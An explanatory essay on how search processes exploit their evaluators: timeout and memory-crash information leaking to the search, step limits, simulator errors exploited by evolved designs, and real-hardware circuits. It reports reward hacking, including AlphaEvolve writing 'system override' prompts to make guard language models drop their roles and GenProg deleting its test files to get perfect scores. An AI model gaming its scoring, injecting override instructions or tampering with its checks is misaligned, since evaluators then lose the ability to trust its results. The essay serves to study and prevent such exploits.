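If the simulation finishes instead, the probability that the host is idle is 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is the same either way. Shannon's entropy formula measures it:

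$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad H(0.1) \approx 0.47.$$

One evaluation therefore carries $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53$ bits about the load.

Repeating the evaluation while the load stays the same adds less than another 0.53 bits, because the second result partly duplicates the first. If the run-to-run variation is independent, the two results together carry about 0.74 bits. Two timeouts raise the probability that the host is busy to nearly 99%. But 18% of the time one run finishes and the other doesn't, which leaves the host as likely to be busy as not.

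These figures depend on the candidate as much as on the host. A design that takes 5 seconds always finishes and one that takes ten minutes always times out, however busy the machine is, so neither result carries any information about the load. A search will collect far more of this information if its best designs take close to the time limit than if they are quick.

Now replace the wall-clock limit with a step limit. The simulator can count its rounds of approximation and give up after $N$ of them. If candidate $x$ needs $n(x)$ rounds, its score is

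$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } n(x) \le N,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each round takes longer on a busy host, but the design needs the same number of rounds, so it either always passes or always fails. The result therefore carries no information about the load. This assumes that the simulator does its arithmetic the same way every time, which is easier to ensure on one machine than across several.

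With the wall-clock limit, the 0.53 bits are only about load. They help determine whether another program was running, but not how the processor multiplies numbers or how many cores it has. A long log might show that timeouts cluster on weekday afternoons, but this would mostly reflect when the office is busy. Timeouts can carry information about a processor's design only if running times vary with that design in a recognizable way. For example, a simulation slows down when its data no longer fit in a cache, so a log that covered circuits of many sizes might show roughly how big the cache is. The amplifier has the same parts in every simulation, so its log is unlikely to contain such a pattern.

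The bits also measure a correlation, which is useful only to someone who has "idle or busy" in mind as a question. The amplifier search has no such question. Many search methods fit a statistical model of the form

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the recorded score, $f(x)$ is the quality of the design and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Say the borderline design meets its targets about as well as the earlier example and scores 0.85 on Monday, then zero on Tuesday. The method can put the difference down to $\varepsilon$, as noise, or lower its estimate of $f(x)$, as a fault of the design. Over many evaluations the average comes to 0.425, and a worse amplifier that reliably scores 0.5 will rank above it. A search that evaluates each candidate only once may simply conclude after one timeout that those 20 component values are bad.

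In both cases the method reaches a conclusion about amplifiers because it has no variable for the computer's load. The record still contains evidence of that load. These methods usually assume that $\varepsilon$ is independent from one evaluation to the next, but timeouts cluster when the computer is busy. A statistician who checked that assumption would notice the clusters and start investigating the computer.

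### Running out of memory

Crashes can be more informative than timeouts. In the protein search, suppose that predicting how one long sequence folds needs 40 gigabytes of memory on a host with 64. The prediction succeeds if nothing else is running and crashes if another program is using 30 gigabytes. If these two conditions are equally likely, a single result shows which one holds and so provides one full bit of information. The timeout provided less because running times fluctuate, whereas the memory that a given calculation needs is usually close to fixed.

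A sequence that needs 80 gigabytes crashes on this host at any load, so its crash gives no information about load. Somebody could in principle measure the free memory by trying sequences of different lengths. Each attempt can halve the range of possible values, so six attempts would locate the amount to within one gigabyte out of 64, provided that the free memory didn't change between attempts.

A protein search doesn't choose its sequences for that purpose. It records zeros for long proteins because the machine runs short of memory. Its statistical model then starts to predict low scores for long proteins in general, and the search moves toward shorter ones, as if length itself made a protein bind badly to its target.

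For memory, the counterpart of a step limit is a fixed allowance. The evaluator could reserve 32 gigabytes for each prediction and fail any prediction that needs more. The 40-gigabyte sequence would then fail every time, so its failure would carry no information about the load. However, most of the reserved memory would sit unused while the short sequences run, and some long sequences that the machine could have handled would never get a proper score.

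### Which hosts to compare

An allowance of 32 gigabytes works on the 64-gigabyte machine but not on a 16-gigabyte laptop. The independence condition is always relative to a set of hosts, so an evaluator that meets it for one set may fail it for a larger one.

If the set contains only one machine in one exact state, even the 60-second wall-clock limit passes, because there is nothing to compare. Across different loads on the same machine, the step limit passes but the wall-clock limit fails. Complete time protection, if anyone achieves it, would stop other programs from changing the simulation's speed, but an old processor would still be slower than a new one. Once the set includes different types of processor, the step limit may fail too, because small rounding differences could make a candidate need one more round on one machine than on another.

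A deterministic emulator, a program that imitates one fully specified processor instruction by instruction, goes furthest in removing the host's effect on the score. If the circuit simulator runs inside the emulator and the evaluator counts emulated instructions instead of seconds, every correctly working host with enough memory returns exactly the same score, so the evaluator passes across all of them.

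The scores would still show the arithmetic of the emulated processor. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. This happens on every host, so it carries no information about which host is running the emulator. But it does affect the scores, and a design could benefit from such an error. If we widen the comparison to include emulators of other processors, the condition fails again. When the emulated processor is the same type as the host's, what the scores show about its arithmetic is also true of the real processor.

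### Keeping a map of the crashes

Some optimizers need to be exposed to the host. *Feasible-First Exploration for Constrained ML Deployment Optimization in Crash-Prone Hierarchical Search Spaces* (Lysenstøen, 2026) describes a search for the best way to run an image-recognition network on a particular graphics processor (GPU). The search chooses among five networks and sets the number format, supporting software and how many images to process at once. It tries to maximize accuracy while keeping response time within 20 milliseconds and memory use within 512 megabytes. There are 2,160 basic combinations, but the search gets only 25 trials. When Lysenstøen picked combinations at random, 63 to 74% of the trials crashed or broke a limit, depending on the GPU.

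The method uses these failures in two phases. In the first, the search makes random changes to a current configuration and sometimes accepts a worse one. A crashed configuration never becomes the current one, but it stays in the history as part of what Lysenstøen calls an "implicit map of invalid regions". If the first few timed runs of a trial average more than 100 milliseconds, five times the limit, the evaluator aborts the trial. When a setting such as a number format fails three times in a row, the search stops proposing it for the next eight trials. The first phase normally lasts until the history contains at least five successes and three failures, with a cap of 15 trials. In the second phase, a standard optimizer uses the whole history, including crashes, to estimate where good and bad configurations lie.

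The map's contents depend on the GPU. One 8-bit number format took 500 milliseconds or more on the T4, at least 25 times the limit, while on the much faster H100 every batch size from 1 to 32 could meet the limit. The same search code therefore builds up different histories on different machines, although it has no variable for the machine and keeps only records such as "this number format has failed three times". Lysenstøen tested five types of GPU. Telling five equally likely types apart takes about 2.3 bits, which three well-chosen trials could in principle supply.

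This exposure is deliberate and sensible, because a configuration that is fast enough on an H100 may be too slow on a T4. On a laptop GPU, the two-phase method found the best network in 8 of 10 runs, while the standard optimizer alone found it in 3. On the T4, each found it in 3 of 5 runs. These samples are small, and on the laptop the two-phase method's average accuracy was no better than that of random search, which also found the best network in 8 of 10 runs. But 74% of random search's trials failed, compared with 42% of the two-phase method's.

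An earlier version of the search had neither the early aborts nor the temporary bans. On the T4 it kept returning to the 8-bit format and found the best network in only 2 of 5 runs, so recording failures was of limited use until the search also acted on them. In one run on another GPU, the A100, the improved version still got stuck among configurations that were too slow to be useful but not slow enough to trigger an abort.

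### Counting calls instead of seconds

The answer to a problem in pure geometry does not depend on the host machine. In *RadonBench*, Xu, De Loera and colleagues (2026) look for sets of 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three dimensions, or 21 in four. However the points are split into two groups, the regions the groups span must not share a point with whole-number coordinates. Nobody knows whether such sets exist.

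One of the five search methods that Xu and colleagues compare uses a language model to edit a Python program that proposes sets of points. They budget this method in counted steps, allowing each version of the program up to 1,000 calls to the routine that finds shared points. Any further call returns a dummy answer that counts as a failure, so the program can't treat an exhausted budget as a solution. Each version starts from the same random seed, and a separate evaluator rechecks up to 32 proposed sets after the budget closes.

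A busy machine slows this search but doesn't change its budget of calls. All 40 edited programs, 20 in each dimension, used exactly 1,000 calls. Neither run found a solution, although both found sets with only one shared point. The run in three dimensions took 4.88 hours and the one in four dimensions took 47.58 hours, so the same number of calls can take about ten times as long.

The host can still affect the score in some ways. The budget covers only one kind of call. It doesn't count checks of whether the points are in convex position, and it doesn't limit other work between counted calls. A program that stops with an error, for example because it ran out of memory, scores zero, though none of the 40 programs triggered the error flag. The routine also treats any answer from its mathematical solver other than a clear "infeasible" as a shared point, so a solver failure caused by trouble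 on the host would be scored as a defect in the set of points.

The candidates here are Python programs, which can ordinarily read the clock. Unless something prevented it, a program could stay within its 1,000 calls and still propose different points when the machine was busy. A list of 20 component values can't do this, so the independence condition is much easier to meet for amplifiers than for code.

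### What it costs to keep the host out

The most obvious drawback of a step limit is that nobody knows when the search will finish. Suppose the engineer sets $N$ to the number of rounds an idle host completes in 60 seconds. A thousand candidates that all run to the limit would take 16.7 hours on that host, but 23.3 hours if other work slowed it by a factor of 1.4. With the wall-clock limit, the total would be 16.7 hours in both cases, which matters if the engineer has a deadline.

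Steps are also hard to compare between methods. For this reason, Hao and colleagues compared circuit-sizing methods by wall-clock time, which depends on the machine but uses the same unit for every method. Xu and colleagues did not match their five methods for computing effort and decline to rank them by efficiency, noting that one tested grid position and one candidate from an evolved program are not interchangeable trials.

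A simulator that hangs between two counted steps will never reach $N$, so in practice most evaluators need a wall-clock limit as a backstop. A generous limit, say an hour, will rarely be reached, but the engineer still has to decide what happens when it is. If the evaluator records a zero, the scores again depend on the host, though less often. If it discards the attempt and runs it again, the scores stay independent of the host, but a candidate that hangs every time can block the search indefinitely. Halting the whole run and alerting the engineer is the safest choice for independence but the least convenient for the engineer.

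Hiding the failures themselves is hard. If the evaluator returns only the successes, the search gets no warning about bad regions and may keep going back to them. The missing results also reveal failures, since if the search submits ten candidates and gets nine results, one must have failed. Filling the gap with a fixed value doesn't help either, because a fixed value of zero carried the original 0.53 bits.

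Sorting failures by cause is better. A circuit that needs more than $N$ rounds would also fail on an idle machine, so the search can safely receive that result. If a simulation crashes because another program took the memory, the evaluator reruns it later and records the crash in a log that only the engineer reads. This requires an evaluator that can tell the two causes apart, whereas a single failure reward, like the −1 in the netlist search, does not. Some of the information in the log can still reach the search if the engineer reads it and excludes the most memory-intensive circuits from the next run.

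## Simulator errors that designs can exploit

If the engineer sets a step limit, fixes the memory allowance and hides the crash log from the amplifier search, each design gets the same score on every host. The scores can still be wrong, because a simulator only approximates a real amplifier. A search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will tend to keep those whose simulated scores are too high.

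Write $q(x)$ for how well design $x$ would perform if somebody built it, $q_1(x)$ for the value that follows from an exact solution of the simulator's equations, $q_2(x)$ for the value that the computer's calculation produces, and $q_3(x)$ for the score that the search receives. Then

$$q_3 - q = \underbrace{(q_1 - q)}_{\text{physics}} + \underbrace{(q_2 - q_1)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{(q_3 - q_2)}_{\text{surrounding software}}.$$

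Physics errors come from wrong or missing laws. Computation errors come from rounding, limits on the size of numbers, and dividing time or space into steps. Surrounding-software errors come from the programs that run the simulation, apply its rules and report the result.

A mathematician who solved the equations by hand would reproduce the errors in the physics, but not those in the computation or the surrounding software. A design that exploits wrong physics therefore shows nothing about computers, while one that exploits the other errors reflects details of how the evaluator works, such as its step size, even though the model has no variable for them.

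### Where the stories come from

Many of the best-known cases are anecdotes that researchers used to tell each other at conferences. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 of them, all about evolutionary search, which copies candidates with random changes and keeps the better ones. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

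*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for machine learning more broadly, with 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new firsthand accounts. The other ten come from publications and interviews, and the original researchers added details to some of these. Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests staged to see whether an AI system would misbehave, because they wanted surprises from research with other aims.

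Neither collection can show how often optimizers exploit simulators. The ratio of 32 to 90 only reflects what the editors chose, and nobody knows how many other runs produced nothing worth submitting. People are also more likely to report an absurd result to a mailing list than an amplifier whose simulated gain is 1% too high, and they can't report an exploit that nobody noticed. The true rate could be higher or much lower than the stories suggest. The stories are better evidence that particular exploits happened, and usually of how they worked.

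### Carbon atoms on a single point

William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search looked for arrangements with low energy under the model. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point.

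A toy formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two atoms at distance $r$ contribute an energy of $-e^{-r}$. This attraction fades with distance and might fit the data reasonably well at the distances found in real molecules, but the formula omits the strong repulsion between real atoms at very short range. A pair's energy is lowest at $r = 0$, where it is −1, so placing 60 atoms at one point gives all 1,770 pairs the lowest possible energy.

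The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled this out. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another solution that scored very well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The mathematician would get the same pile of atoms from the same formula. The exploit would work on any computer, or without one, so it contains no information about the machine that ran the search.

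### Energy from the time step

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. For swimming, the simulator at first used Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for ordinary movement, but the errors add up when movement is fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

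A weight on a spring is enough to show where the energy comes from. Take a weight of 1 kilogram on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, pull it out by 1 metre and let go. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, Euler's method gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + v\,\Delta t = 1 + 0 \times 0.01 = 1,$$
$$v_{\text{new}} = v - 100\,x\,\Delta t = 0 - 100 \times 1 \times 0.01 = -1.$$

The energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\,x^2$, was 50 joules before the step and is 50.5 joules after it. The weight has picked up speed, but the spring is still stretched as far as before, so the step has created half a joule.

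For a weight that oscillates with angular frequency $\omega$ (here 10 per second), every step multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2$. This factor is 1.01 in the example, so the energy grows 2.7-fold over 100 steps, or one simulated second. A weight that oscillates ten times more slowly gains only 1% in the same time. Sims's creatures had driven joints and moved through water, so their figures would differ, but the formula shows why rapid twitching was an advantage.

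Halving the time step to 0.005 seconds reduces the growth from 2.7-fold to 1.65-fold. A twitching swimmer is thus adapted to a simulator setting that has no counterpart in water.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that set the step size automatically. To save computing time, it used large steps for bodies with few cells and smaller steps for bodies with many cells, which it estimated to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became large enough that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the energy from those pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground.

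The step size mattered so much because a cell can sink further into the ground during a longer step. In a made-up example, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step supplies 100 times as much energy. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed the step rule.

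This exploit is more closely tied to the host computer than the swimmers' was, because the step rule existed only to save computing time. Small robots and large time steps also reduced the processor's work per simulated second. But evolution selected those robots for how they moved, and the lighter load was a side effect.

### A brake with no force

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design control software for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

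The controllers braked so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store. Lehman and colleagues explain that such numbers rolled over to zero, much as a six-digit odometer goes from 999,999 to 000,000. The simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. Correct arithmetic would have produced an enormous force and one of the worst scores possible.

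The amplifier search could do something similar without any fault in the software. A circuit simulator repeats its approximations until they stop changing by much. Suppose it stops when the calculated gain changes by less than 0.1 decibels, and that for one awkward circuit each change is 90% of the one before. When the simulator stops, the changes still to come add up to about

$$0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 0.9 \text{ decibels}.$$

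If the approximations approach the true value from above, a circuit with a true gain of 99.1 decibels is scored at 100 and meets the target. For a circuit whose changes shrink tenfold at each step, the remaining error is only about 0.01 decibels. A search near the target would therefore favour circuits that are hard to solve, though nobody asked for that and the model has no variable for how hard a circuit is to solve.

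### Rules applied in order

Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a multiplexer problem, where the task is to learn which of several input signals to pass on. The system evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve the problem. Hodjat's team suspected a scoring fault, so they tested one solution on every possible case, and it was correct every time. It relied on the order in which the platform's logic engine evaluated rules.

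With two signals, a selector that is either 0 or 1, and an engine that stops at the first rule that applies, these two rules are enough:

1. If the selector is 1, pass on signal B.
2. Pass on signal A.

The second rule doesn't need to mention the selector, because the engine reaches it only when the selector is 0. If an engine checked the rules in the opposite order, signal A would always go through. Part of the solution is in the engine, so copying only the rules would leave that part out. Lehman and colleagues fairly count this as a legitimate surprise and not as a bug, because the multiplexer did work when run with that engine.

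Software around a simulation can also take over the task. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separately trained program controls each unit on one side. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the rewards rose as hoped. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the units had run out of the area where the trained programs controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took command and fought fairly well. The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take control.

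Leaving the area won battles because of how the developers had connected the training software to the game, not because of any rule of StarCraft combat.

The boundary between computation and surrounding software is not always clear. Some of Sims's jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. The error could count as part of the computation or the surrounding software, but not as physics, because the laws Sims meant to simulate would not produce such a jump.

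### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Pure mathematics involves no physics that a simulator could get wrong, so any gap between the score and the truth must come from how the evaluator states or calculates the problem. For *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, the Google system that had found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit, on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a set of points, and an evaluator scored the best object each program found within a fixed time.

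AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It also placed 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle, which other researchers had tried for months to do without success.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. It appeared in the first problem they tried, which asks how large a certain integral of a function can be. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimation method and got impossibly high scores. They write that if they tried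 the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

They mention one cause in particular, which is that evaluators replace a condition on infinitely many points with a check on finitely many. Take a problem that asks for a function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with the lowest possible average, on condition that $f$ is never negative. The correct answer is $f(x) = 0$. Now let the evaluator check the condition only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and consider

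$$f(x) = -c\,\sin^2(10\pi x).$$

This is exactly zero at all eleven points, so it passes the check. Halfway between them it drops to $-c$, and its average is $-c/2$. Since it passes for every $c$, a search can improve the score without limit by its choice of $c$.

A check at every hundredth would catch this function, but not $-c\,\sin^2(100\pi x)$. In either case, somebody who saw only the winning function could work out how far apart the evaluator's checked points were.

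In another case, the problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph (a network of points joined by lines) for each share of lines present. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one by its two shares, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve of minimum values bulges upward in places, and a straight line between two points on a bulge passes below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and so got a smaller area than the proven optimum.

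Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by extending the curve from each point horizontally to the left and with a slope of 3 to the right. Neither extension can fall below the true curve, because adding lines to a graph can't reduce the number of triangles, and raising the share of lines by 0.01 raises the minimum share of triangles by at most 0.03. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

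Georgiev and colleagues set out to report on every problem they tried, including the failures, so their work is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes. But it doesn't give a rate of cheating, because they describe exploits in only a few places and took precautions beforehand in others. For example, when looking for cylinders that all touch each other, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube so that AlphaEvolve couldn't exploit numerical inaccuracies with nearly parallel cylinders.

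### When the simulator is a neural network

Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly train AI systems in simulators that are themselves learned models. They describe an early example from 2018, in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then used an evolutionary method to train a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In the real game, monsters throw fireballs at the player. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing at all in some runs, and that extinguished fireballs as they formed.

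Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a controller tends to visit situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. Their controller also had access to the network's hidden state, which they compared to access to a game engine's internal memory.

This error would remain even with exact arithmetic, since working through the network's equations by hand would also make the fireballs go out. In that respect it resembles the carbon atoms example. But a learned simulator can learn facts about a computer from its training data, as the network trained on the amplifier's timeouts could. A search using that network as its evaluator would avoid circuits that were slow to simulate on the old machine, even on a host fast enough to simulate them all.

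Georgiev and colleagues used language models as the simulator in a more recent experiment. They invented a puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about what is behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

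Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee $110. They earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about how they would answer other questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and the programs began telling the guards to drop their roles. The final version announced a system override and ordered the guard to answer truthfully, which earned the full $110.

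The method that trained the Doom controller adjusted the controller's parameters and kept what scored well, so it needed no description of the simulator. AlphaEvolve's language model, by contrast, could describe the guards as language models with instructions, and it wrote a plan to override those instructions. Restricting the world model to doors and prizes would have blocked that plan, but not a search that tried many wordings and kept the ones that earned the most.

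### What the exploits reach

Most of these exploits affect only the design. When Feldt's simulator recorded a force of zero, the computer was doing ordinary arithmetic, and its other programs were unaffected. The same is true of the carbon atoms, the swimmers and the function that passes the grid check. If somebody built the brake, it would fail, perhaps disastrously, but the host computer would be unharmed.

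The StarCraft units' behavior had a slightly wider effect. They changed which program gave the orders by leaving the area, but that program was part of the same game and the change lasted only until the battle ended.

One case in Lehman and colleagues' collection did alter the host. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. In some experiments, it scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave perfect scores to that program and the others. The deletion outlasted the run that caused it and changed other candidates' scores, which an ordinary simulator error would not do. A game-playing program in the same collection also affected other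 programs, by making its opponents run out of memory.

GenProg's candidates are programs, and the one that deleted the files must have had permission to do so. The amplifier search outputs 20 numbers, and the simulator only does arithmetic with them, which makes such effects much less likely but doesn't strictly rule them out. If a badly written simulator used one of those numbers to choose a place in memory without checking its range, an extreme value could overwrite unrelated data. Attackers have long exploited such faults in ordinary software. An engineer who wants to exclude them has to check the simulator's code as well as its equations.

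### Are these just modelling errors?

A sceptic could reply that engineers already know every simulator is approximate, and they test a design before relying on it. On this view, a simulated swimmer that gains energy from time-step error involves the computer no more than a bridge collapse caused by a wrong figure for the strength of steel.

The reply is completely right about the carbon atoms. It is also right about the danger in most of the other cases, because they waste effort and produce bad designs but give the optimizer no influence over the machine. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit too, since a search that exploits a fault also reveals it. Feldt's experience led to early work on using evolutionary search to test software.

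But an optimizer turns rare errors into common ones. Suppose a fault gives a perfect score to one design in 10,000. An engineer who picks a single design without a search has a 0.01% chance of hitting it. A search that tries 10,000 designs at random has a chance of

$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%,$$

and once it hits the fault, that design comes out on top. If designs close to the fault also score a little better than they should, the search will move towards it and the chance is higher still. A simulator that is accurate enough for checking designs may therefore not be accurate enough for searching among them.

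The designs also differ from the bridge in what they adapt to. The strength of steel is part of the subject that the model describes, but the designs came to depend on three things that aren't: the size of a time step, the largest number a computer can store and the order of rules in an engine. Leaving the computer out of the model didn't prevent this, because the computer still calculated the scores.

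The designs adapted mostly to software and number formats, which are the same on every host that runs the same program. A deterministic emulator would reproduce Feldt's overflow and Sims's free energy on every machine. So these cases show selection for features of the computation, which is weaker than selection for effects on a particular host. Only the cases of deleted files and exhausted memory involve effects on the host.

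### Exact sums, cautious scores and second opinions

For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but exploitable evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. Exact arithmetic has no rounding, and with enough memory it has no overflow, so it would have exposed Feldt's brake at once. It is slow partly because the fractions grow. Multiplying two fractions with ten-digit denominators can give one with a twenty-digit denominator. Exact arithmetic would not have helped with Sims's swimmers, because the step from 50 to 50.5 joules involves no rounding. That error comes entirely from treating speed and force as constant for a hundredth of a second.

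Conservative scoring handles such errors by giving a design credit only for what the evaluator can guarantee. In the grid example, suppose the evaluator knows that the slope of $f$ is never steeper than $L$. Between two checked points 0.1 apart, $f$ can then drop at most $0.05L$ below the lower of the two values. If the evaluator requires at least $0.05L$ at every checked point, the cheating function fails because it is zero there. The same requirement also rejects $+c\,\sin^2(10\pi x)$, which should pass because it is never negative.

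Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar loss on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. They counted only the small cells of space that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's best sofa, although they estimate the true volume at 1.84.

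The easiest remedy is often to rescore the winning design by a different method. For a polynomial problem, Georgiev and colleagues checked values at a limited number of points during the search and at more closely spaced points afterwards. For a problem about overlapping triangles, they calculated areas with a geometry library and confirmed them by sampling points. Sims's swimmers would have failed a test with half the time step, because a creature that really swims keeps its speed when the step changes.

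Two simulators are a useful check on each other only if they have different faults. If both use Euler's method with the same step, they will agree about the twitching swimmer. The second simulator also becomes a weaker check each time the engineer uses it to reject a winner and then restarts the search, because over many rounds this selects for designs that exploit errors in both. Kumar and Garrabrant described the same pressure for human auditors, and the physicists with the carbon model encountered a version of it after a single patch.

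Building the winning design and measuring it avoids the simulator's errors. But researchers who scored every candidate on real hardware have evolved circuits that exploit properties of the chip and the laboratory that no simulator had included.

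## How selection exploits hardware that no model describes

An engineer who no longer trusts the circuit simulator could build every candidate amplifier and measure it on a workbench. Simulator errors would no longer affect the scores, but anything near the bench that can disturb a voltage would, including things the engineer has never thought about.

### The same search with different scores

The same search code could take its scores from a simulator or from real amplifiers on a bench. Either way, it would pick 20 values, receive a score, keep the better designs and try again. When the scores come from the simulator, the search is planning in the model, so a property of real amplifiers that the equations leave out can't affect the ranking. If the search selects on real runs instead, that property can affect the ranking even if nobody has an equation for it.

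*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) loosely sorts optimizers into two groups. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs a good one. A control process has only one attempt and must steer it well, as a heat-seeking missile does in flight. Selection can happen inside a model, as when engineers train a robot's controller in a physics simulation, or in the world, as in biological evolution. Demski writes that a search inside a model "can only do as well as its model can tell it". Biological evolution is not limited in this way, because an animal's survival can depend on any feature of its surroundings.

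A small calculation shows how selection can act on a cause that nothing in the optimizer represents. Suppose the search holds 100 amplifier designs that would all score 0.85 on an idle host. Half of them need a lot of memory to simulate. On a crowded host these crash half the time, so they average 0.425. If the search copies designs in proportion to their average scores, and $p$ is the share that need little memory, the share in the next generation is

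$$p' = \frac{0.85\,p}{0.85\,p + 0.425\,(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The share rises from 50% to 67%, then to 80%, and reaches 97% after five generations. The formula contains two average scores and no variable for memory. The formula works only if copies inherit their parents' memory use and the score depends on that memory use. A search that planned in the model would predict 0.85 for every design, so the share would stay at 50%.

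Selection of this kind doesn't need a computer. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, made of platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. Threads of iron grow between the electrodes where current flows, and threads that carry no current tend to dissolve. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current supply, which let more thread grow. In about half a day, one dish could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz tone, and Pask grew another that could detect magnetism. Nobody had specified which threads should respond to sound, and the dish contained no model of sound.

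### A circuit that used disconnected parts

The best-known experiment with real hardware used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by writing to its memory. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a 10-by-10-cell corner of such a chip and a string of 1,800 bits to set the cells' functions and connections. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

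Distinguishing the two tones is easy with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower tone has a period of one millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A desktop PC ran the evolutionary search, starting with 50 random strings. To test a string, it reset the chip, loaded the string, and had a tone generator play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. If $i_t$ is the reading for burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz bursts, the score was

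$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from recombining and mutating parents, and better strings were more likely to be chosen as parents. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations take about two weeks, close to the two to three weeks Thompson reports.

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by only 0.7%. This difference corrects for the integrator, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. A useless circuit that just connects the input to the output should score zero, because its average voltage is the same for both tones. Without the correction, such circuits scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them, even though no string of bits referred to the integrator.

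By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000 and then tried to find out which cells the best circuit used. A program fixed one cell's output at a constant value, tested the circuit, and kept the change if the score did not drop. After many repetitions and some manual checking, only 32 working cells remained.

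Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no neighbouring cell used its output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected the others through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A conventional diagram of the circuit would have shown them as irrelevant.

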